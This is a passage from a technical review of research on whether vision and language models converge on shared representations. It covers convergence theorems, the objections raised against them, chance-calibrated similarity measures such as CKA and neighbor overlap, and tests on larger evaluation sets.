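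Ziyin and Chuang say six things break the result, including weight decay and training with infinitely small steps, which removes the gradient penalty and leaves the solution dependent on the starting values. The most serious for vision and language models is a change of labels. The theorem allows different inputs but requires the same labels, and agreement fails if one network has to predict a transformed version of them. A vision model that fills in missing patches and a language model that predicts the next word don't share labels, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

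Ziyin and Chuang point out that their mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so none is simpler as a function or needs more capacity. Their mechanism still favors some of these equivalent solutions over others, and without such a preference the simplicity argument could not determine the geometry.

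Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, gave the original version of the proof and tested it on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits. They trained pairs of six-layer networks independently, and every layer of one became aligned with every layer of the other, whether the networks were linear or had a nonlinear step between layers. They also found positive agreement between many layers of two vision transformers, but nearly any account of convergence would predict that. In the linear model, all the layers can agree because the middle ones do little meaningful computation, as Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge. That is unlikely to be true of the middle layers of a large language model.

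### Weight decay and starting values

*From Plato to Aristotle* finds that weight decay produces agreement when both runs use the same kind of data. This seems to contradict Ziyin and Chuang, but they give the two networks differently transformed inputs. In the two-feature example, weight decay also leads to the same strengths if both networks have the same *z*₁ and *z*₂.

The paper studies a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix, *E*, and reconstructs it with another, *W*. Here too, the network can remix the compressed representation without changing the output. With infinitely small steps and no penalty, training never changes the quantity

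$$C = EE^{\top} - W^{\top}W$$

*C* therefore keeps its initial value, which determines how strongly the final representation stretches some directions relative to others. Two runs with different random starting values almost certainly end with a CKA below 1, however much data they train on. Weight decay removes this dependence on the starting values by selecting one geometry.

In the experiment, each run trained on its own sample of at least 256 examples. Without weight decay, 0 of 48 pairs of runs agreed at any finite sample size, whether measured by distances, neighbor sets or CKA, and 0 of 500 agreed with infinite data. With weight decay and at least 4,096 examples, the researchers could be 95% confident that more than 90% of pairs would agree. Very small starting values had the same effect as weight decay. The tests were strict, so failing them doesn't mean that two runs differed greatly.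 The CKA test, for instance, required a score within 0.01 of perfect. Even without weight decay, the runs came to agree on which directions of the data to keep, so they represented the same content with different geometry.

The theory's predictions were less accurate for nonlinear networks trained on small images. The researchers compared the nine numbers each network computes just before its output. As predicted, all 96 pairs trained with weight decay on 250,000 images agreed on distances and neighbors. But all 96 pairs trained without weight decay also agreed on neighbors, although the researchers had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable. They had also predicted that small starting values, which had worked in the autoencoder, would make agreement reliable at this size, but they did not. Weight decay thus helps outside the linear model, but nonlinear networks can agree on neighbors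 without it.

### Training goals that share only the order of distances

The runs above had the same training goal. *From Plato to Aristotle* also proves the result mentioned earlier about two contrastive goals, whose learners come to agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. One learner uses InfoNCE and the other a spectral contrastive loss. If *D* is the squared distance between two inputs for the InfoNCE learner, the other learner arrives at

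$$D' = 2\big(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\big)$$

where *t* is the temperature. With *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 3 become 1.26 and 1.90. Because this function always increases, the larger distance stays larger, but the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5.

The researchers tested this by computing the exact optimum for each learner on simulated samples. They compared the distances between eight test inputs. With up to about 270 million examples, none of the 96 pairs agreed on the full order of distances. With 17 billion, close to the number the theory predicted, 94 did. The distances themselves still differed at the largest sample size, about a trillion examples, but inverting the function above made them agree.

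In networks trained on 500,000 images, by contrast, none of the 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral runs agreed even on neighbors. The increasing function that best converted one network's distances into the other's removed a median of only 15% of the mismatch left after rescaling and shifting, whereas the theory predicts 100%. In 136 pairs of pretrained vision and language models, such a function accounted for about 0.1% of the mismatch or less. Distortions of this kind therefore do not explain why distances differ between today's vision and language models.

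### Positive pairs that show the same scene

Balestriero and LeCun prove a result that requires no labels. It concerns a version of joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) that predicts that the two members of a positive pair have the same representation, so training penalizes the squared distance between their representations. A network could minimize this penalty by giving every input the same representation. The theorem's main case rules that out by requiring whitened representations, in which each number has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others.

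The theorem assumes, as the PMI derivation does, that the world has a finite number of states and that observations in each modality correspond one-to-one with these states. If positive pairs link the same states with the same probabilities in every modality, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, then separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to rotation. Because of the one-to-one correspondence, a representation of images or of texts is equivalent to a representation of states, so both models have the same training problem and the same solutions.

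That leaves uniqueness. Suppose the world has four equally common scenes, a beach, a harbor, a street and a station, and each scene gets a single number. Half of the positive pairs show the same scene twice. The rest mostly link the beach with the harbor or the street with the station:

| First member | Same scene | Other coastal or other city scene | Each of the remaining two |
|---|---|---|---|
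| Any scene | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Giving the two coastal scenes +1 and the two city scenes −1 satisfies the whitening condition. Only 10% of pairs then have different numbers, with a squared distance of 4, so the loss is 0.4. Grouping the beach with the street instead gives a loss of 1.8. The coast and city solution has the lowest loss, and it is unique except for swapping the signs.

In general, uniqueness depends on the table

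$$K(z,z') = \frac{\pi(z,z')}{\sqrt{p(z)\,p(z')}}$$

where *π* is the probability of a pair and *p* that of a state. Apart from the constant pattern, its eigenvalues, *μ*₁ ≥ *μ*₂ ≥ …, measure how well different patterns of values survive the step from one member of a pair to the other. They are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the example. A representation of *k* numbers is unique up to rotation if *μ*ₖ is larger than *μ*ₖ₊₁. With two numbers per scene, the example would fail this condition, because the second and third eigenvalues are tied.

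If the two modalities use different pairs, the distance between their representations after the best rotation is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\mu_k - \mu_{k+1}}\,\|K_1 - K_2\|$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the eigenvalues belong to the second table. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the error never exceeded 18% of Balestriero and LeCun's bound.

#### Good and bad pairs

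Real observations also contain details that the other modality doesn't share, such as the wording of a caption or the angle of a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun call these details nuisance. Two captions that different people wrote for one scene share the scene but not the wording, which makes them a good positive pair. Two halves of one caption, or two crops of one photograph, also share nuisance, and a model trained on them may represent it. For any two whitened representations of *k* numbers, the average squared distance after the best rotation is at least

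$$2k(1-\rho)$$

where *ρ* is the share of the representation that the scene explains, for whichever model has the lower share. On captioned photographs from Flickr, with *k* = 32, Balestriero and LeCun estimated *ρ* at 0.80 for a text model trained on good pairs and 0.61 for one trained on next-token prediction. The bound puts the squared distance from DINOv2 at no less than 12.6 and 25.1. The measured values were 33.5 and 40.3, so nuisance in the text model explains only part of the disagreement.

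Balestriero and LeCun describe next-token prediction as a JEPA with bad pairs. The next-token loss has one term that moves the representation of a text toward the vector of the next token, and another that keeps it from matching every token. The pairs are bad because each consists of a text and its own continuation, which share an author and a style. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their theorem about nuisance doesn't strictly apply here, because texts and tokens have separate encoders.

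### Two objections to the uniqueness condition

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) accepts the algebra but argues that the theorem guarantees nothing for the best kind of pair, in which both members show the same scene, as with two captions of one photograph. If every pair is of this kind, all the eigenvalues equal 1, so none is larger than the next. In the four-scene world, grouping the beach with the harbor and grouping it with the street then both give a loss of zero, so two optimal models could disagree completely about which scenes are similar. With 60 scenes and 8 numbers per scene, the optimal solutions form a family with 436 dimensions, and rotations account for only 28 of them.

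The one exception is a representation with one fewer dimension than there are scenes. It is unique, but if the scenes are equally common, it places all of them equally far apart, so it contains no information about which ones are alike.

Li's objection depends on how one reads the theorem. Balestriero and LeCun's formal definition also allows pairs of different but related states, such as successive moments, and the eigenvalues can differ for those pairs. Li acknowledges this but replies that the theorem still doesn't apply to the experiments, because the proof assumes that a caption determines the whole picture, and it never does. Li's reply seems right. Something must make real networks place similar scenes close together even when each training pair shows only one scene. Balestriero and LeCun say that training on finite data relies on the network's built-in biases, so the explanation again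 depends on the simplicity bias that the theorem seemed to make unnecessary.

Li finds that only one of the four main theorems, the bound on nuisance, still holds when all pairs show the same scene. The bound can show that alignment must be poor, but it cannot guarantee that alignment is good.

Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for whitened representations, but their experiments use a penalty that pushes the representations toward a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They assume without proof that uniqueness also holds under this penalty. Xu (2026) shows in *Good Views Are Not Enough* that this assumption can be false.

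Xu's smallest example has two scenes with two observations each. A model that represents only the scene produces just two values, which fit a bell curve badly. Four values, 1.3 and 0.1 for one scene and −0.1 and −1.3 for the other, fit better, and the improvement outweighs the penalty for separating observations of the same scene. The total loss is below 0.369, while any model that represents only the scene has a loss above 0.417. Every optimal model therefore represents some nuisance, meaning variation between observations of the same scene. Swapping the two values within one scene gives another optimal model, which is not a rotation of the first.

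Xu's larger example has 513 scenes and 512 numbers per representation, and combines the Gaussian penalty with whitening. A model that represents only nuisance has a loss of 1.27, while every model that represents only the scene has a loss of 2.18. But both of Xu's examples are deliberately extreme. In the larger one, two scenes make up half of all observations, which makes a smooth bell curve very hard to match. The proof also guarantees only that nuisance accounts for at least 0.015% of the variance in the optimal model. The proof refutes the general assumption but doesn't show that the problem is large in practice.

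Information that is a nuisance for alignment can be useful for other tasks. Xu built a small task in which the next token depended on both the scene and the wording. A whitened JEPA represented the scene more accurately than a next-token model but predicted the token worse, with a loss of 0.674 compared with 0.387. When the token depended only on the scene, the JEPA predicted it slightly better. A language model may therefore align less with vision models because it represents an author's style, which helps it predict text.

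### Do better pairs improve alignment in practice?

Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders on the same texts with good pairs, bad pairs and next-token prediction, then measured their neighbor overlap with a fixed DINOv2 model. The first row uses 1,000 Flickr photographs and the others the original Wikipedia benchmark:

| Training texts | Good pairs | Next-token | Bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
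| Flickr captions | 0.232 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Texts of 2.16 million web images | 0.108 | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| Texts of 50 million web images | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| Texts of 940 million web images (larger encoder) | 0.184 | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Good pairs score highest in every row. On Flickr, the researchers also gave a next-token model two captions of the same image in sequence, and its overlap rose only to 0.132. The result therefore depends on how the model uses the paired captions as well as on having them. The encoder in the last row is the one mentioned earlier that outscored all their ordinary language models. It was trained on 116 billion tokens, while the two largest of those models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, were trained on 15 to 18 trillion. Another run, with twice the weight on the Gaussian penalty, reached only 0.121, so the result is sensitive to the settings.

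The claim of 42 times fewer samples is based on two runs of the larger encoder. With good pairs, it reached an overlap of 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while next-token prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million. But Balestriero and LeCun did not score the next-token model any earlier, so it may have reached that level long before. Each good-pair sample also contains three texts, which reduces the advantage to 14 times in tokens. Li considers the comparison too limited to use as quantitative evidence. The runs also had different batch sizes and step sizes, and the researchers tuned the settings only for good pairs. The factor of 42 is therefore not well supported, although there is good evidence that good pairs outperform next-token prediction on equal data.

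Another problem is that most of the web texts came from a model with access to the images. Each image came with its original web description and two captions generated from the image by LLaVA, an AI model that uses CLIP's image encoder. The text encoder therefore received visual information indirectly, even though it was never given an image. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced LLaVA's captions with a paraphrase written without access to the image, the overlap on the Wikipedia benchmark fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison with 70-billion-parameter language models thus depends heavily on captions that already contain visual information. The comparisons in the table are more reliable because all three methods used the same texts.

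Most of these tests vary only the text side, and DINOv2 learned from crops, which are bad pairs by Balestriero and LeCun's definition. Video allows a test of both sides because a clip has many frames and can have many captions. They trained image and text encoders from scratch on 7,000 clips. Overlap was 0.067 when both sides had good pairs, 0.059 when only text did, 0.043 when only images did, and 0.039 when neither did. However, DINOv2 agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on different frames (0.132). This fits the bound for mismatched pairs, under which two models can agree because they learned from the same kind of pair, even a bad one.

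## Correcting similarity scores for chance agreement

A similarity score can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. For neighbor overlap, the score expected by chance depends only on the number of inputs and neighbors, so it is the same for small and large models. For CKA, it also depends on the models. Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can score higher by chance because of their width (how many numbers make up a representation) and their depth (how many layers they have). They then repeated the Wikipedia caption experiment with a correction for both.

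### Why wide models get a higher CKA

Suppose two unrelated models each represent each of *n* inputs by *d* independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The diagonal of each model's kernel holds the inner product of each input with itself, which is about *d* because it is a sum of *d* squares. The inner product of two different inputs averages 0 and is typically about √*d* in size. As *d* grows, the diagonal entries therefore become much larger than the rest. This happens in any such model, whatever it represents, but CKA counts it as agreement.

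The *n* diagonal entries add about *nd*² to the numerator of CKA, while the products of the other entries cancel on average. Leaving aside the subtraction of averages, this gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{n d^2}{n d^2 + n(n-1)d} = \frac{d}{d+n-1}$$

With 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations of 128 numbers would have a CKA of about 0.11. The score would be 0.50 for 1,024 numbers and 0.89 for 8,192, the width of the widest model in the experiment. When *d* is much smaller than *n*, the formula is roughly *d*/*n*, the rate Gröger and colleagues give.

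Width also inflates the scores of models that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the true agreement is. In their example, a pair of models with a true CKA of 0.25 would score about 0.63 when the width and the number of inputs are both 1,024.

The numbers in a trained network's representation are correlated, so the network behaves as if it had fewer dimensions. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average CKA of two models after the inputs of one are shuffled:

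$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

PR, the participation ratio, measures effective dimension. It is 1 if a representation varies along a single direction and *d* if it varies equally along *d* directions. In the first two layers of the BLOOMZ language models, it was 134 for the smallest model and between 242 and 249 for those with at least 1.7 billion parameters. So the chance level of CKA rises with size in real models too, though much less than one would expect from their widths alone.

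Unbiased CKA, also called debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal and averages zero for unrelated models. Most other measures have no ready-made correction like this.

### Why searching through layers raises the score

The score reported for the Wikipedia experiment is the highest among all pairs of layers, and the highest of many chance scores is above their average. Suppose a vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 are unrelated, and the scores for their 384 pairs of layers vary independently around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score would average about 0.13. If both models had twice as many layers, there would be 1,536 scores, and the highest would average about 0.134.

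Gröger and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same slow growth. If *μ* is the average chance score, *σ* describes its spread and *M* is the number of layer pairs, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant *C*. The bound holds even if the scores depend on one another. To test the effect, they generated pairs of unrelated artificial models with 2 to 128 layers of random numbers. The highest CKA rose with the number of layers, although there was nothing to find.

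### The correction

The remedy is to measure what the whole procedure would report if the two models were unrelated:

1. Compute the score exactly as it will be reported. In the Wikipedia experiment, this means comparing every pair of layers and keeping the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random one, and recompute everything, including the maximum. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model. Repeat this a few hundred times.
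3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in one list, sort it, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold *τ*. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. Any score below the threshold also becomes 0.

For a measure with a maximum of 1, the last step is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

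The highest overlap in the 2024 experiment was 0.16. If the threshold were 0.012, slightly above the average chance level of 0.01, the calibrated score would be (0.16 − 0.012)/(1 − 0.012), or about 0.15, so the correction would change very little. The correction matters much more for CKA. For the largest BLOOMZ model, *From Plato to Aristotle* reports an average raw CKA of 0.384 and an average threshold of 0.184, which would give a calibrated score of about 0.25.

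Shuffling breaks the link between the two models' representations but leaves each model's representations intact. The threshold therefore reflects the models' actual widths and correlations, without a separate formula for each similarity measure. If two models are unrelated, their calibrated score is guaranteed to be above zero at most 5% of the time, provided the inputs are interchangeable. If the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffling has to account for the groups.

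The calibration has to take the highest score across all pairs of layers within each permutation. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair separately and then took the highest result, the scores of their artificial models still rose with depth.

### Results for 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the 204 pairs of vision and language models in the Wikipedia experiment, using the original 1,024 images and captions. Every pair scored above chance on both CKA and neighbor overlap. After correction, both kinds of measure therefore support the first of the hypothesis's three claims, that models are similar.

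The second claim, that similarity grows with scale, fared differently. For each measure, they correlated the scores with the language models' rank in language skill, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
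| Neighbor overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKA over shared close neighbors, *k* = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Procrustes similarity rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and scores the remaining distance. It takes so long to calibrate that its row covers only the pairs with DINOv2 models.

After calibration, the measures that use all the distances lose much of their trend, while those based on neighbors keep theirs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend came mostly from width and depth. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so "disappears," their word for the CKA trend, is a little strong. Unbiased CKA also gives a puzzling result. Its chance level is already zero on average, so calibration should hardly change it, yet its correlation falls from 0.65 to nothing. *From Plato to Aristotle* applied the same estimator to its own set of models, where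 the correlation went from 0.37 to 0.36, and could not explain the difference.

Gröger and colleagues found a similar difference between the measures for video. They compared the same language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, on 1,024 captioned clips. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with language skill, while neighbor overlap showed one only for the two larger video models. This suggests that a weak model in one modality limits how much a better model in the other can increase agreement.

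### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on shared neighborhoods, described on their project page as "who is near whom". The distances can still differ, so two models could both place the tiger next to the lion and the zebra, while one puts the lion twice as far from the tiger as the other does. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who discussed relations between things in the *Categories*.

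They call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. Two models that agreed on all distances would also have the same neighbors, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but the reverse doesn't hold. Evidence for shared neighbors therefore fits both hypotheses, and the Aristotelian one is the weaker claim. It doesn't include the endpoint that Huh and colleagues derived, where two ideal learners agree on every distance.

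The trends in the table do not by themselves show that models disagree about nearby distances, because ordinary CKA is dominated by distant pairs. To look at short distances, Gröger and colleagues used CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which turns the distance *r* between two inputs into the similarity

$$e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The bandwidth *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. At the smallest bandwidth, 0.1, raw CKA was close to 1, but calibrated CKA was about zero, and agreement between most pairs of models was indistinguishable from chance. At a bandwidth of 0.5, agreement was above chance but leveled off as the language models improved, and dipped slightly for the largest. The researchers conclude that models agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on the exact distances between them.

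The result at a bandwidth of 0.1 is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. At that bandwidth, two inputs at a distance of 1 have a similarity of about 2 × 10⁻²², and even at a distance of 0.3 it is only 0.01. If few inputs are closer together than that, each kernel contains little besides its diagonal, which leaves almost nothing to compare. The measure may then give a score of zero whether or not the models agree at this scale.

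Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training goals may stretch distances differently while keeping their order. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested a similar idea on pretrained vision and language models. Rescaling and shifting one model's distances removed most of the mismatch with the other's, but a more flexible function that keeps their order removed almost none of the rest. The remaining mismatch therefore comes mostly from distances that the two models order differently, even though the models share more neighbors than expected by chance.

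Even before calibration, the trend with language skill was clearest for the ten nearest neighbors and flattened for the nearest hundred. Gröger and colleagues take this to mean that larger models improve mainly in their agreement on the closest items. Larger evaluation sets are needed to test whether the ten nearest neighbors out of 1,024 inputs are really close. The researchers leave open why models would converge on neighborhoods but not on overall geometry.

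### Can calibration remove a real trend?

In October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle* questioned part of this conclusion, that the global trend disappears. Its argument is about combining calibration with a search for the best layers. The chance level of neighbor overlap is the same for every pair of layers, so subtracting it leaves the ranking of models essentially unchanged, but the chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer. When the procedure recomputes the maximum after each shuffle, it tends to pick the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the real models agree most.

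This happened with BLOOMZ. The highest chance level was in the first two layers of every model but one, while the best real scores mostly came from the last tenth of the layers. From the smallest model to the largest, the average raw score rose from 0.336 to 0.384, and the threshold rose by about the same amount, from 0.135 to 0.184. But the pairs of layers that produced the raw scores had thresholds of only 0.107 to 0.121, so calibration subtracted a growing chance level that came from other layers. When the researchers subtracted those pairs' own thresholds instead, most of the upward trend returned.

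They measured trends in four families of language models, comparing each with 17 vision models on the Wikipedia pairs. A family's trend is the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models. It is 1 if larger models always score higher and −1 if they always score lower.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Best layers, raw | Best layers, calibrated | Middle layer, calibrated | Last layer, calibrated |
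|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5, from 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3, from 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3, from 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7, from 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

With the best layers, calibration removes the trend in BLOOMZ, removes most of it in OpenLLaMA, and reverses it in LLaMA-1. The trend remains in Pythia because the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that calibration would lower the Pythia trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.03. However, they also forecast the thresholds from each model's own representations, and these forecasts were accurate. Combined with the raw scores, the forecasts determined how two Pythia models would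 rank after calibration in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 rankings were correct.

At fixed layers, with no search, the calibrated CKA trend is positive in all four families, so the researchers conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

#### What the LLaMA-1 reversal means

The LLaMA-1 result is the most striking in the table, but it supports the objection less clearly than the BLOOMZ result does. In LLaMA-1, the highest chance level and the best real score both came from late layers. From the smallest model to the largest, the threshold rose by 0.033 and the raw score by only 0.014. Subtracting the chosen layers' own threshold left the trend at −0.91. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum gave −0.88, although the researchers had predicted that the trend would stay positive. Debiased CKA, which needs no shuffling, also gave a negative trend of −0.38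 with the best layers.

For the best layers of LLaMA-1, Gröger and colleagues seem to be right that raw CKA grew no more than chance agreement did. The positive trend appears only at the middle or last layer. Neither way of choosing layers is clearly correct. A fixed position such as the last layer could miss the best match more in some models than in others. But searching for the best layers makes the result depend on whichever layers happen to score highest, and these can differ between models.

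#### Depth, or one layer with a high chance level

*From Plato to Aristotle* also disputes the explanation based on depth. If the number of comparisons inflated the maximum, the highest of all the shuffled scores should clearly exceed the average shuffled score of every single pair of layers. In the 136 pairs of models checked, it exceeded the highest of those averages by only 0.00006. Neighboring layers of a real network are much alike, so hundreds of comparisons are barely more likely than a few to produce a high score by chance. In the artificial models of Gröger and colleagues, by contrast, every layer was independent.

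In real models, the single pair of layers with the highest chance level raises the threshold, and that level comes from effective dimension. The depth effect in these models is thus mostly the width effect at whichever layer it is strongest, so a deeper model doesn't need a higher threshold just because it has more layers. The correction still works because the shuffling accounts for both effects.

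### Capping extreme values can change the direction of a trend

*From Plato to Aristotle* also repeated the comparison without the cap that Huh and colleagues put on extreme values, and only scaled each vector to length 1. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, with the average shuffled score subtracted, the trends reversed:

| Measure | With capping | Without capping |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.70 | −1.00 |
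| Neighbor overlap | 0.84 | −0.92 |

Without capping, CKA fell with every increase in size for all 17 vision models. The reversal in neighbor overlap matters more for the Aristotelian hypothesis, which depends on that measure having a robust trend. Calibration cannot prevent this kind of reversal, because the researchers had already subtracted chance agreement in both columns.

There are good reasons to prefer the capped version. Without capping, the average CKA above chance was only 0.007 to 0.014, compared with 0.113 to 0.130 with capping, and the average overlap above chance was about half as large. The reversed trends are therefore differences among very low scores, and the extreme values that dominate those scores may have little to do with what an image or caption is about. The table also covers only one family at one depth. Still, the direction of a trend should not depend on a technical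 step that most summaries of the hypothesis omit, and no independent test has established that capping at the 95th percentile is the right choice.

### What the two studies leave undecided

Neither study settles whether agreement on overall geometry grows with scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* only partly reproduced the contrast that Gröger and colleagues found. Over its 187 pairs of models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and language skill from 0.50 to 0.40, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed at 0.51. The difference between the two drops was 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.24, so it could be zero. In the original study it was 0.40. The two sets of models are not identical, and the newer one lacks the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the largest model in the 2024 comparison.

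Another of its results supports Gröger and colleagues. When the researchers varied the size of the vision models instead of the language models and compared only last layers, the trend was −0.04 for CKA above chance and 0.71 for neighbor overlap. This contrast appears without any search through layers. It could still arise because the vision models' chance level grows faster than their agreement, which the researchers haven't tested.

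The samples are also small. With three model sizes, there are six possible orders, so even a perfect trend in LLaMA-1 or OpenLLaMA would occur by chance one time in six. Pythia was the only family with a confirmatory test, and in that test the trend remained after calibration. All these size trends come from a single set of 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. A more decisive test would choose the layers and the treatment of extreme values in advance, then compare many sizes of one family on several sets of inputs.

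Shuffling also corrects for only one kind of uninteresting agreement. Even untrained networks inherit some agreement from their inputs. That agreement depends on the correct pairing, so shuffling destroys it and calibration counts it as real. *From Plato to Aristotle* raises the same concern about caption length. If complicated pictures tend to get long captions, and a language model places captions of similar length close together, its neighbors could match a vision model's for a reason that has little to do with a shared model of the world. Shuffling captions only among others of similar length would show how much of the agreement comes from length.

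## Larger evaluation sets and other measures of agreement

Most of the evidence for shared neighborhoods comes from sets of about 1,000 pairs, where the ten items nearest to a picture may not be very similar to it. Koepke and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia caption experiment with sets of up to 15 million pairs, and the neighbor overlap between a vision model and a language model fell almost to zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* replies that a larger set tests a finer kind of agreement. Other researchers kept the sets small but used different measures, comparing the links that hold all the items together or the directions from one item to another. They concluded that models share more than local neighborhoods.

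### Neighbors among 1,024 items

Koepke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car and its caption. If a small set contains only one other car, both models choose it as the nearest neighbor, the vision model because it looks like a car and the language model because its caption mentions one. In a much larger set, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same car model, whatever the pose. Each neighbor is better than the one from the small set, but the two models no longer choose the same one.

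Their measurements show how far away the neighbors in the original experiment were. In DINOv2, the cosine similarity between an image and its ten nearest neighbors averaged 0.717 among 1,024 images and 0.888 among a million. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, the average rose from 0.400 in the smaller set to 0.701 in the larger one. With vectors scaled to length 1, the neighbors in the larger set were roughly 37% closer for images and 29% closer for captions.

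This affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, which says that models converge on local neighborhoods. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues argue that agreement at this scale mostly reflects broad categories, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is still coarse.

### From 1,024 pairs to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for their neighbors in increasingly large sets, first up to a million Wikipedia pairs and then up to 15 million from LAION, a collection of web images with texts. They removed duplicates because near-identical pairs would match in any two models. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1.

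With *k* instead set to 1% of the set, or 150,000 neighbors per query in the largest set, the score stayed about the same. The models therefore still agreed on which items were broadly similar, but hardly agreed on which ten were most similar.

The remaining overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance, since unrelated models would score about 0.0000007 with ten neighbors out of 15 million. (The paper gives a factor of 800, which would be correct for a million pairs.) Koepke and colleagues reply that this ratio is irrelevant, because identical representations would agree on neighborhoods of every size. They also examined some of the nearest neighbors that still matched in the largest sets and found that most of these were near-duplicates their filter had missed.

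A fixed *k* might give lower scores in larger sets for any two models, however similar. To check this, the researchers compared models of the same modality. With *k* = 1, the overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Models from the same family are easy comparisons, so DINOv2 and CLIP, which share no training recipe, are a fairer test. Their overlap was lower, but much more stable than the overlap between image and text models. No pair from one modality lost more than half its overlap over a range of set sizes in which the overlap between modalities fell about fiftyfold.

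The fall doesn't seem to come from a particular choice of models, layers or captions. It also appeared with larger versions of both models, with CLIP in place of DINOv2, and with Gemma and Mistral in place of OpenLLaMA. Choosing the best layers again for each set size made little difference. When an AI model wrote captions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia images, the scores were higher but still fell. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared text with video and text with audio, in sets of up to 100,000 items.

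Set size also affects whether better language models agree more with vision models. On the million Wikipedia pairs, better language models overlapped more with DINOv2 when *k* was 1% of the set, but this trend disappeared when *k* was 10. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether fine agreement grows with scale, and it counts against the hypothesis. It isn't conclusive, because if every model's overlap fell tenfold, the differences between models would too, and a real trend could look flat on a plot. A rank correlation would show whether the better models still tend to score higher.

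Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure, such as categories, but arrange the items within a category differently. They draw the same conclusion from their tests with long captions of ImageNet photographs.

### The reply about scale

Suppose two maps show the same towns, but the second map misplaces each town by about a kilometer in a random direction. If a town's ten nearest neighbors are up to 30 kilometers away, the two maps will give nearly the same list of neighbors. Now suppose both maps also show every house, with the same error. A house's ten nearest neighbors may be within 100 meters, so the two lists will have almost nothing in common. The maps agree as well as they did before, but comparing the lists now tests their agreement at a much smaller scale.

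*From Plato to Aristotle* makes this argument about neighbor overlap and supports it with a theorem. Take one input and its *k* nearest neighbors in model A, and choose any cutoff distance in model B. Let *X* be the number of those neighbors that model B places beyond the cutoff, and *Y* the number of other inputs that it places within the cutoff. The number of neighbors that the two models don't share is always between *X* and *Y*. If the inputs are independent draws, there is a cutoff at which *X* and *Y* have the same expected value, *κ*, and

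$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{neighbors not shared}] - \kappa\,\big| \le \sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

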